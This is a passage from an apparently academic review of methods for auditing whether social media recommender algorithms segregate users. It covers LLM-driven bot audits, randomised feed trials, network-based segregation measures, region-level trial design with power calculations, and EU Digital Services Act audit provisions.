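Another way to make bots more realistic is to let a language model choose their responses. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) does this by giving the model a topic and a stance. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues tested X with 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, education and political type. OpenAI's GPT-4o read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers planned to use 1,120 accounts, but verification failures reduced the number to 826.

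From 5 to 28 November 2024, each account had four scheduled sessions a day on the personalised "For You" feed and four on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in "For You" than in "Following".

| Kind of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
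| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

These are relative changes. Toxic posts, for example, rose from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Three of the changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero: left-leaning posts for all accounts, left-leaning posts for left-leaning accounts, and toxic posts for right-leaning accounts.

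The "For You" feed probably made the political posts seen by the two groups more different. It showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts, while the number shown to left-leaning accounts did not clearly change. Right-leaning posts increased by a similar percentage for both groups, which can still widen the gap between their shares. For example, if right-leaning posts made up 10% of one group's feed and 20% of the other's, these increases would bring them to about 12% and 25%.

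The ranking model may not cause all of this. "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching feeds changes both the ranking and the pool of posts. The pool seems to matter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a 120-account audit that Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran during the same election. In that audit, right-leaning accounts benefited most from exposure outside users' networks.

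The agents also used X in a way few people do. They opened the replies to 57% of posts, liked 6% and followed only 13 accounts in 243,259 decisions, and the recommender was learning from this behaviour. Running dozens of copies of each persona made the estimates more precise, but the results still depend on eight left-leaning and six right-leaning personas. X has also changed its ranking since 2024.

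### A tight network that was not one-sided

In *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) audited Twitter's friend recommender by measuring network structure directly. In autumn 2022 they opened 20 accounts, each following one candidate for the US Senate. Ten then followed everyone that Twitter's "Who to Follow" box suggested. The other ten ignored the box and followed people whom their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers compared these accounts with a sample of 928 real followers of the same candidates.

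| | Followed recommendations | Followed retweets | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts on the candidate's side, Republican | 20% | 79% | 43% |
| Contacts on the candidate's side, Democratic | 41% | 51% | 47% |
| Density of links among contacts, Republican | 0.19 | 0.13 | Not measured |
| Density of links among contacts, Democratic | 0.18 | 0.07 | Not measured |

The recommender led accounts into more tightly connected networks that were also less partisan. An auditor who looked only at the links could have called these networks echo chambers. A plausible explanation is that the recommender suggested popular accounts that follow one another. The typical recommended contact had hundreds of thousands of followers, compared with fewer than 30,000 for contacts found through retweets.

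A less partisan network doesn't necessarily have more ties to the other party. Duskin and colleagues interpret the higher E-I index of the recommended networks (0.61 for Republican accounts, against −0.58 for those that followed retweets) as a greater proportion of ties across party lines. But these values match a calculation that counts everyone outside the candidate's party as external, including people with no political leaning. If 20% of contacts are on the candidate's side, the index is (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, even if the other 80% have no political leaning.

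The real followers fell between the two sets of bots on partisanship, which fits the idea that people combine recommendations with their own choices. Each group had only five accounts, so a few early suggestions could have had a large effect. An auditor would also need to compare the contact lists of the Democratic and Republican accounts to test whether the recommender brings the two sides together.

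### Finding communities in the feeds of bots

Community detection could make that comparison across many accounts. The network should link each account to the items its feed showed it, whether or not the account opened them. A network of what the bots watched would mostly reproduce the script, because bots trained on a left-wing playlist and bots trained on a right-wing one would form two communities on any platform.

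The histories also need to vary as much as real ones do, because a thousand bots trained on two playlists represent only two kinds of user. Bandy and Diakopoulos took a better approach in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2021), modelling accounts on users from different Twitter communities. They found that the algorithmic feed increased exposure to niche partisan accounts and reduced exposure to bipartisan sources. Sampling histories from a panel, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did, would be better still, provided that the auditor corrects for any deliberate oversampling.

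Several bots should replay each history, because even bots with the same history receive different feeds. Suppose bots with the same history share 50 of every 100 recommendations, bots from the same community share 30, and bots from different communities share 10. The 30 should then be compared with 50 rather than 100.

The auditor needs a comparison to interpret the overlap of 10, such as the overlap under a chronological feed or in what the real people watched next. If people from different communities shared 15 of their next 100 videos, the feed's recommendations overlapped less than their actual viewing did. Earlier recommendations would still have influenced that viewing, as they do in the counterfactual-bot experiment.

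All the bots should run at the same time, because feeds change with the news. If an auditor pooled Ibrahim and colleagues' feeds from 27 weeks, an algorithm might group the accounts by week instead of by party. Those feeds contained 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos, an average of fewer than two per video, so many pairs of accounts probably had few videos in common. Adding accounts would give each one more chances to share a video with another, though it would not make any two feeds more alike. Grouping videos by creator would increase the overlap, but the choice of what to count can change the result, as in the dispute over whether to count Facebook news by website or by story.

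Testing 200 histories with three bots each under two feeds would take 1,200 accounts, more than Morosini and colleagues managed to open. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused just over 150 accounts by clearing their watch histories between experiments. With that many accounts, the test would take about eight rounds, and the auditor should run both feeds for a given history in the same round.

The auditor also has to check that the platform registered what the bots did. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), TikTok banned five bots near the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. The accounts' watch histories were almost complete, but most accounts had lost their likes and follows. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found in a pilot that passively watching political videos was not enough to personalise the feed, so the researchers added active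 searches and checked each account's recommendations before using it. Without such a check, an auditor could find little difference between two groups of bots and conclude that TikTok treats them alike, when the platform had not registered any difference in their behaviour.

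## Experiments that change real users' feeds

Bots can show what a feed offers, but not how people respond to it over weeks or months. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign real users to different feeds by chance. The groups are alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the cause. Researchers have run several such experiments on large platforms. Most measured what individual users saw, did and believed, and very few measured how much users had in common.

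### Taking the ranking away

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a reverse-chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the default ranking. The sample had more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. Their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

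In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing points to the trial's supplementary material, which shows that the chronological feed gave users more political content from like-minded sources as well as from mixed ones. Both could rise because the feed contained more politics overall. If a user goes from ten like-minded posts and five mixed ones to fourteen and seven, the balance hasn't changed. The published averages therefore don't show whether exposure became less segregated, with liberals and conservatives seeing more of the same things.

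Guess discussed two companion trials in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* One reduced posts from like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes. The first is more relevant here because it probably made the feeds of the two parties' supporters less different, yet it had no detectable effect on how those supporters felt about each other.

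*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a trial that removed personalisation on a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop. The platform showed randomly chosen posts to 2 million users, while 6 million kept the usual feed. Over a month, among users shown random posts, time on the platform fell by 35% and the number of toxic posts viewed (mainly attacks on minorities) fell by 27%. The number of toxic posts shared fell by only 20%, because these users became more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and Kalra could rule out changes as small as five percentage points.

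The same data show how much personalisation separated two kinds of user. Among people who had previously seen the most toxic posts, those with the usual feed saw 38 in a month, while those shown posts at random saw about 19, or 49% fewer. Among people who had previously seen the fewest, the number rose from 10 with the usual feed to 13 with random delivery. The gap between the two groups therefore fell from 28 posts to about 6. Part of the fall came from lower use, since random delivery led the first group to view 23% fewer posts of all kinds, which alone would have reduced the toxic posts they saw from 38 to 29. The rest came from a change in the mix of posts. This is unusually direct evidence that a ranking model kept two groups' exposure apart, although people who differ in their interest in toxic posts do not necessarily belong to opposed groups.

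A consumption network built from individual posts would probably have missed this. Users with the random feed viewed about 212 posts a month. If the platform drew those posts from a pool of a million, two users would have about 0.04 posts in common on average. Raw modularity tends to be high in such sparse networks, so an analyst might conclude that random posts had split the audience.

### Personalised podcasts

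*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a large trial that did measure how users differed from each other. The trial gave some Spotify users podcast recommendations based on the music they played, and gave others the most popular podcasts in their demographic group. Personalisation increased podcast streams by 29%. It also reduced the variety within each user's listening by 11.5% and increased the diversity of listening across users by 6%. Each user's listening therefore became narrower and less like other users' listening, which is the pattern that critics of recommenders fear.

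The comparison feed accounts for some of this. Recommending the same hits to everyone in a demographic group makes those people more alike. Personalisation would therefore seem to divide users by comparison, even if it left them no further apart than no recommendations would. As with the simulated Amazon shoppers, greater distance between users also doesn't mean that they formed groups.

Holtz and colleagues also found that listening changed in parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. This supports the suspicion that recommendations influence what users choose on their own.

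### Switching the algorithm on and off

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed in the summer of 2023, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of switching the algorithm on for previous chronological users and off for previous algorithmic users. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

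| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, but switching it off did not move them back. A full reversal would appear in the second column as about −0.12 for political views. The margin of error there is about 0.04 either way, so the data rule out a reversal of that size.

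The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. After the trial, Gauthier and colleagues compared what the chronological feed would show to users who had started on it. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm had shown users accounts that they then chose to follow, and posts from those accounts would still appear in the chronological feed.

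However, nobody in the trial had the algorithm switched on and then off. The two columns describe different people, who were not randomly assigned to the feed they used before the trial. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the data for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

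Trials that only switch ranking off, like that of Guess and colleagues, measure the effect of removing ranking from people who have already used it. This may be much smaller than the effect of never having had ranking, because participants in that trial had built their lists of friends and pages under a ranked feed and kept those lists when the ranking was removed.

The trial also shows why a change in opinion is weak evidence about segregation. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of political posts in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%. The algorithm raised the conservative share for both groups, but more for Democrats, so the gap between them shrank slightly, from 47.0 points to 44.9. But Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion, while Democrats' views hardly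 moved. The two groups' opinions may therefore have diverged even though their feeds became slightly more alike. The sample is too small to be sure, and posts by political activists were an exception, because the algorithm favoured activists from each user's own side.

### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers have kept a ranked feed but changed the kind of content it promotes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down the feed. Moving them down reduced affective polarisation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

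*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 American users, over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Taken together, the rankings reduced the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. Users became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The effect on the study's broader index of affective polarisation was very small, at 0.027 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

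Only two of the five rankings individually had a statistically significant effect on polarisation. One moved constructive posts up and toxic posts down, and the other added news from 95 sources to the feed. The news ranking probably also gave users more sources in common, because everyone's news came from the same list. A third ranking, which replaced political posts with ones that a language model rated as likely to appeal to both parties, probably also gave users more sources in common, but it had no detectable effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues recorded 196 million items that users saw and 84 million acts of engagement. An analyst could use those records to build a network for each ranking and check whether overlap and dislike changed together.

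A trial on Bluesky led by William Brady tested the effect of engagement ranking. It ran for the eight weeks around the same election and compared engagement-based and chronological feeds with one that diversified content (Northwestern University, 2026). The Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* reports that 2,000 Republicans and Democrats took part. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. These figures show that engagement ranking can increase outrage in a feed, but not whether the two parties were angry about the same posts or different ones.

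### When people engage with posts they dislike

Angry engagement can move a network score in the wrong direction. Suppose a site has left-wing and right-wing audiences of equal size, and each user engages with ten posts a month. At first, each user likes nine posts from their own side and writes an insulting reply to one from the other side. The ranking model then promotes posts that attract replies, and the mix changes to seven likes and three insults.

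If the analyst groups users and posts by side and counts every engagement as a link, bipartite modularity falls from 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Measured segregation halves even though the number of insults triples, because the added links between the sides are all hostile. A network of likes alone would score 0.5 in both months, because nobody likes a post from the other side.

The opposite error could occur when a feed demotes outrage. Doing so may hide the only posts that both camps view, which would make the camps look more separate even if they disliked each other less. The ranking that moved toxic posts down in Stray and colleagues' trial could have had this effect.

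Engagement is a poor guide to what people want, especially in politics. The Twitter users surveyed for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* liked political tweets less when engagement ranking had chosen them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues proposed in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (August 2026) that replies help explain such mismatches.

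Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds through a browser extension. They did not change anyone's feed, so the study is observational. Participants described their own values using a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and societal security, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers then compared the participants' ranking of the values with the ranking in the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

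Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts did not match people's own, and neither did the values in posts that Democrats replied to.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
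| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values and X's algorithm learns to show them more such posts, because it gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. They cite earlier work by Mochon and Schwartz on a "confrontation effect", in which people engage more with posts that contradict their ideology.

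The news article *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) described the promoted posts as bait for anger, but Epstein and colleagues did not measure anger or dislike. Someone who ranks tradition low may still enjoy a post about a family recipe.

The evidence on replies is also limited. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 events from 149 people, and replies were 6.8% of engagement events, which suggests about 65 replies. In a replication, the correlation for promoted values was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still negative for Democrats (−0.20). This difference could arise without a personal feedback loop if the algorithm promoted the same values to everyone and those values suited Republicans better.

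For the clustering question, the main limitation is that the analysis of promoted posts covered only accounts that users already followed. It left out posts from strangers, which probably account for many encounters between opposed camps. Epstein and colleagues also didn't build a network. Their study supports the claim that X promoted posts that fitted many users' stated values poorly, and it makes it plausible that replies played a role. It doesn't show that angry replies connect opposed camps, and Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs to be tested causally.

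X may have changed since then. IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the platform had cut recommendations of content that provokes anger by an order of magnitude. If that is true, an analyst who compared networks of all engagement before and after the change could see segregation rise because hostile contact had fallen. Building separate networks from likes and replies, and checking the tone of the replies, would help the analyst avoid misreading that rise.

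### Why the clustering question is still open

Clustering depends on what pairs of users share, so an average over individuals can miss it. If a new feed moved half its users to the left and the other half equally far to the right, the average opinion would stay the same. Pisani and colleagues similarly say that the chronological-feed trial on Facebook and Instagram could not show whether the organisation of the debate had changed.

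A small trial can't change a platform's network much either. When 1% of users have a new feed, as in Kalra's trial, only one in 10,000 pairs of users consists of two people who have it. An analyst can compare treated users with each other, with Holtz and colleagues' measure of diversity across users, but the old ranking model still shapes the platform they use.

The usual analysis of these experiments assumes that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. When it does, statisticians call the effect interference, or spillover. On Facebook, for example, a user with a chronological feed still sees what friends share, and those friends find many of the posts through ranked feeds. Ranking models may also learn from the engagement of users in both groups.

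Creators are another source of interference. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that creators learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what is available to everyone. Users in both arms of a trial choose from that same supply, so comparing the arms can't reveal this effect, however large it is.

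Kalra thinks spillover is minimal on TipTop, because users typically don't follow each other and creators have no reason to adapt to a change that reaches 1% of the audience. This makes the estimate for individuals more reliable, but the trial can't measure what would happen if creators had to adapt. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because creators would produce more constructive posts. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that their design can't test it.

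The trials are also short compared with the years over which audiences form. Stray and colleagues argue that users generally adjust to a new algorithm in about three months, and that six months should therefore be enough to observe a lasting response. This may be true of viewing habits, but friendships, followed accounts and creators' careers probably take longer to change. The results from X suggest that followed accounts can preserve the effect of an old feed.

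### Randomising regions and comparing two networks

A more informative experiment would change the feed for whole groups of people who mostly watch, follow and produce content for each other. Suitable groups would include regions with their own language or local media, and communities in the follower network that the analyst identifies from records made before the trial. The platform would need to cooperate, because browser extensions reach only volunteers, and Stray and colleagues could not use theirs to change feeds on mobile apps. In the European Union, a comparison feed should already exist, because the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling.

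The experiment could work as follows:

1. Pair regions that are similar in size, language and past segregation. In each pair, choose one region at random to receive the new feed.
2. Before the trial starts, list the eligible users and fix the groups to compare, such as supporters of different parties. Each group should have members in every region.
3. After at least six months, draw the same number of listed users from each region and the same number of items for each user. Build one consumption network for each arm.
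4. Score the separation between the groups in each network. Then shuffle the log many times within each region, and subtract the average shuffled score from the real one.
5. Subtract the old feed's corrected score from the new feed's.
6. Swap the two regions' labels within some of the pairs, rebuild both networks and repeat the calculation. Do this for every possible combination of swaps.

Each arm needs its own network because in a combined one, about half of all pairs would have one person from each arm, and the overlap in what they watch would reflect both feeds. Shuffling within regions keeps regional differences in the baseline, so the correction doesn't count separation caused by local news as political.

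Suppose the network scores 0.42 under the old ranked feed and its shuffled versions average 0.25, while the figures under the new chronological feed are 0.38 and 0.27. Subtracting the shuffled averages gives corrected scores of 0.17 and 0.11, a difference of −0.06. Ten pairs of regions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign the labels. If 40 of them, including the real one, give a difference of at least 0.06 in either direction, a feed change with no effect would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time.

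The permutation test must swap whole regions between experimental groups because the experiment randomly assigned whole regions. Swapping individual users would treat two neighbours who watch the same local creators as independent evidence. With 100,000 users, even a trivial difference between regions could then look statistically significant.

Equalising activity requires care because the feed itself affects activity. In Kalra's trial, the people who had seen the most toxic posts reduced their viewing the most. If the analyst kept only users who had viewed at least 100 items, the treated arm would lose more of these people and could look less divided for that reason alone. A low quota, such as 20 items, would keep nearly everyone. The analyst should also report the result without equalising, since a fall in use is a real effect of the feed.

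Existing users would bring friends and followed accounts from the old feed into the trial. To avoid this, the platform could also give the region's feed to new accounts from their first day, and the analyst could score these accounts separately. Their scores would come closer to showing what users would have consumed if they had never had the old ranking model. Surveys before and after the trial, along with separate networks for likes and replies, would show whether any change in segregation came with a change in hostility.

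### Statistical power and leakage

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect that really exists. For a simple comparison of two equal groups of individuals, a common rule gives the number needed in each group for 80% power:

n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. To detect the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found, a trial would need about 22,000 people in each group. Knowing people's earlier answers reduces this considerably. If answers before and after the trial correlate at 0.9, about 4,200 per group would be enough. Small effects can easily escape notice in smaller trials. For partisanship and affective polarisation, the margin of error on switching X's algorithm on was about 0.035, so that result does not rule out an effect as small as Stray and colleagues'.

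Randomising regions reduces power because people in the same region resemble each other. For an outcome that the analyst measures in individuals, such as a survey answer, the effective sample is the number of users divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of users per region and ρ is the correlation between users in the same region. With 20 regions of 5,000 users and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is about 51, so 100,000 users provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones.

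For a network score, the number of pairs of regions matters most. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between paired regions, and k is the number of pairs, the smallest difference that the trial could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × s / √k

With s = 0.05 and ten pairs, the smallest detectable change in modularity is 0.044, or slightly more in practice because there are so few pairs. Ten pairs would therefore be enough to detect a drop as large as the 0.11 in Pisani and colleagues' simulated chronological feed. Their redesigned ranked feed reduced modularity by only 0.01, which would take 196 pairs to detect. The analyst can estimate s in advance by comparing paired regions during an earlier period when both had the same feed.

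With five pairs, a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below about 6%, so it misses the usual 5% threshold however large the effect is. Five pairs allow only 32 combinations of labels, and reversing every label gives a difference of the same size with the opposite sign, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32. With six pairs, the minimum is about 3%.

Spillover between regions can hide an effect even when there are enough pairs. Suppose that segregation in each region depends 80% on its own feed and 20% on the feed in the other arm, because some of its users' friends and the creators they watch are there. The measured difference is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the true effect, so 20% leakage removes 40% of the effect. Training a separate ranking model for each arm would prevent some leakage, but a creator with a national audience could still respond to both feeds.

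Researchers can measure some of this spillover by varying the share of users in each region who receive the new feed. In some regions, for example, half of the users could receive it while the other half keep the old one. Comparing those who keep the old feed with users in regions where nobody has the new one shows how much the new feed affects people who don't have it. This requires a third group of regions, which leaves fewer for the main comparison.

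Larger regions leak less, but there are fewer of them. Whole countries would probably leak least, since most have their own media and politics, but the European Union's 27 members would make only 13 pairs, many of them poorly matched.

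## Using the measures in an audit

Few auditors will be able to randomise whole regions. But the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires the largest platforms to examine their own recommenders and let outsiders check the results, and this work could include segregation scores. Reviews of the published audits mention no such score, so it doesn't seem to include them yet.

### What the law requires

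| Article | Duty of the largest platforms | Use to an auditor of clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Describe the recommender's main parameters in plain language | Outlines which signals the ranking uses |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including the recommender's part in them | Makes the platform take a position on the risk |
| 35 | Reduce those risks, for example by testing and adapting recommenders | Produces tests that an auditor can ask to see |
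| 37 | Undergo independent audits | Opens internal records to the auditor |
| 38 | Offer an option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Supplies a comparison feed |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data | Supplies the log |

Article 34, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" but doesn't mention segregation or polarisation. An auditor who finds two separate audiences therefore still has to argue that the separation harms civic discourse. A score that can't distinguish a split between rival campaigns from one between gardeners and football fans is not enough to show this harm.

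Platforms must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks, according to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), as published by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA). A major change to a ranking model could qualify, which would give an auditor a known date for a before-and-after comparison.

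The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, clarified the duty to offer a feed without profiling in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under the guidelines, platforms should present the two options equally and should not nudge users towards the profiled one. While someone uses the non-profiled feed, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them. This makes the comparison between feeds cleaner, but it may leave the platform with less complete records of what people saw on the non-profiled feed, so an auditor may need volunteers to supply them.

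### Enforcement and data access in late 2026

The European Commission has begun to act against recommenders, but for narrowing what users see rather than for splitting them into opposed groups. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objected to "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps recommending similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Two groups of teenagers could fall into the same rabbit hole and end up with more videos in common, so a segregation score would improve as the harm grew.

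A case closer to civic discourse began after Romania's constitutional court annulled the 2024 presidential election. According to the digital rights group EFF, the European Commission is investigating whether TikTok managed the risk of coordinated manipulation of its recommender. The investigation concerns who gained visibility, and a candidate can gain visibility among all groups of voters at once, without the feed splitting them into opposed groups.

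Researchers' access to internal data has moved slowly. The portal for applications opened on 28 October 2025. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*, 103 researchers surveyed by the Irish regulator, which oversees 15 of the 25 designated services, expected to submit 602 applications within a year. Regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had been approved by mid-September, according to conference notes by Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers therefore still could not get even a table of users and items this way, though it may be a modest request in law.

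The rejected application that Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don’t succeed* shows what regulators expect. They asked for TikTok data on paid political content in the Romanian election, and their application failed on five of seven counts. They hadn't proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language, and they hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time periods they wanted. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and security staff should help prepare.

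Article 40 provides a separate route to public data, and the Commission has already enforced it by fining X. But Bruns notes that platforms still dispute which data counts as public.

### What the first audits checked

The first audits of recommenders mostly dealt with disclosure and settings. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how auditors tested Articles 27 and 38 on six services. Facebook's auditor read documentation and looked at a sample change to a recommender, while Pinterest's auditor inspected code. X's auditor had to cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed weren't available. The services also defined "main parameters" differently. TikTok took the term to mean broad categories of signals, while Snap took it to mean the primary factors that determine the output.

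YouTube's auditor came closest to a useful test by comparing recommendations before and after a change of settings, but this shows only that the setting works. To test for segregation, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison for people from different groups and check whether their recommendations had more or less in common after the change. The institute found little sign that any of the auditors had used the platforms' own data.

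The platforms' risk reports have similar gaps. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok's 2025 report handles repeated exposure to similar videos. TikTok uses "dispersion" models to break up such sequences, but the report gives little information on how often similar videos follow one another or whether they become more extreme. TikTok rates the remaining risk as medium, based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. Dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so those removals can't show whether it works.

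Later rounds don't seem to have filled the gap. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on civic discourse in the November 2025 reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) lists child safety, generative AI and scams among the main themes of that year's reports. It also describes how the auditor FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant. Auditors can therefore challenge a platform's reasoning, but they need a standard to judge it against. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors provide one for child safety, but there is no equivalent for segregation.

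### Simulated surfers

The 2019 network in *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* links each film on IMDb, Google Play or Netflix's DVD service to the films recommended on its page. Simulated users take 400 steps through the network, and at each step they either follow a recommendation or jump to a random film. The users are split into 110 groups of ten. Each group has its own starting film and its own probability of following a recommendation, which ranges from 0 to 1 across the groups.

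The main score, evenness, measures how equally a group's viewing is spread over genres:

evenness = 1 − Σ |aᵢ − aⱼ| / (2 × m × a)

The sum is over all ordered pairs of genres. Here aᵢ is the number of films seen in genre i, m is the number of genres, and a is the total over all genres. IMDb's evenness was 11% higher than Google Play's and nearly 4% higher than Netflix's. On Google Play, evenness was about 8% lower for users who always followed recommendations than for other users.

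The paper treats low evenness as a sign of segregation, but evenness is calculated for only one group at a time. If two groups each watch only one of four genres, both have an evenness of 0.25, whether one watches comedies and the other horror films or both watch comedies. The score therefore measures how narrow a group's viewing is, and an auditor would need to add a measure of overlap between groups to test for segregation. The crawler also collected the recommendations without logging in, so the method can't show how a personalised feed treats different people.

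### Starting from a specific risk

Meßmer and Degeling propose that auditors start with the harm rather than the network, by testing specific risk scenarios. They warn of "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to legitimise what they already do. One scenario for clustering might be that, in the month before an election, a feed reduces the number of political videos that supporters of rival parties have in common. This scenario is specific about the people, the period and the content, so evidence could show it to be false. The process should also allow auditors to compare platforms, and to compare audits of the same platform over time.

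Degeling later co-wrote *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026), which adds a way to judge severity by scale (how intense the effect is), scope (how widely it spreads) and remediability (how easily someone could reverse it). The report argues that no single method can measure all of this and that auditors need both observation and experiments. Both proposals give an auditor a reason to calculate a segregation score and a place to report it, though neither supplies one.

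### The polarization footprint

Build Up's method for ranking platforms by affective polarisation is the only one of the three to measure hostility directly. Banim (2025), in *Very Large Online Platforms*, describes a score with three parts, which Build Up has piloted in Kenya:

- Attitude polarisation is how common negative stereotypes, dehumanising language and calls to violence are in the posts that participants see.
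- Norm polarisation is how rarely anyone challenges such language in the comments.
- Interaction polarisation is how far participants divide into clusters that see and follow different accounts.

Participants install an app that, with their consent, collects posts and comments from their feeds, so the data shows what they were exposed to. Local peacebuilding experts label a sample.

The footprint is the sum of the three parts. A platform could get a high total because its users are separate, hostile, or both, so an auditor should report each part individually. The parts can also affect each other. If a group's members never see the insults aimed at them, they can't challenge those insults, so segregation will raise the score for norms.

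Interaction polarisation uses total correlation to measure separation. Total correlation is zero when knowing whether a person sees one account doesn't help an analyst predict which others they see. With four participants and two accounts, it is 1 bit if two people see only the first account and two see only the second. It is also 1 bit if two people see both accounts and two see neither. An auditor therefore can't tell from the score alone whether users are split into rival camps or into people who follow politics and people who don't.

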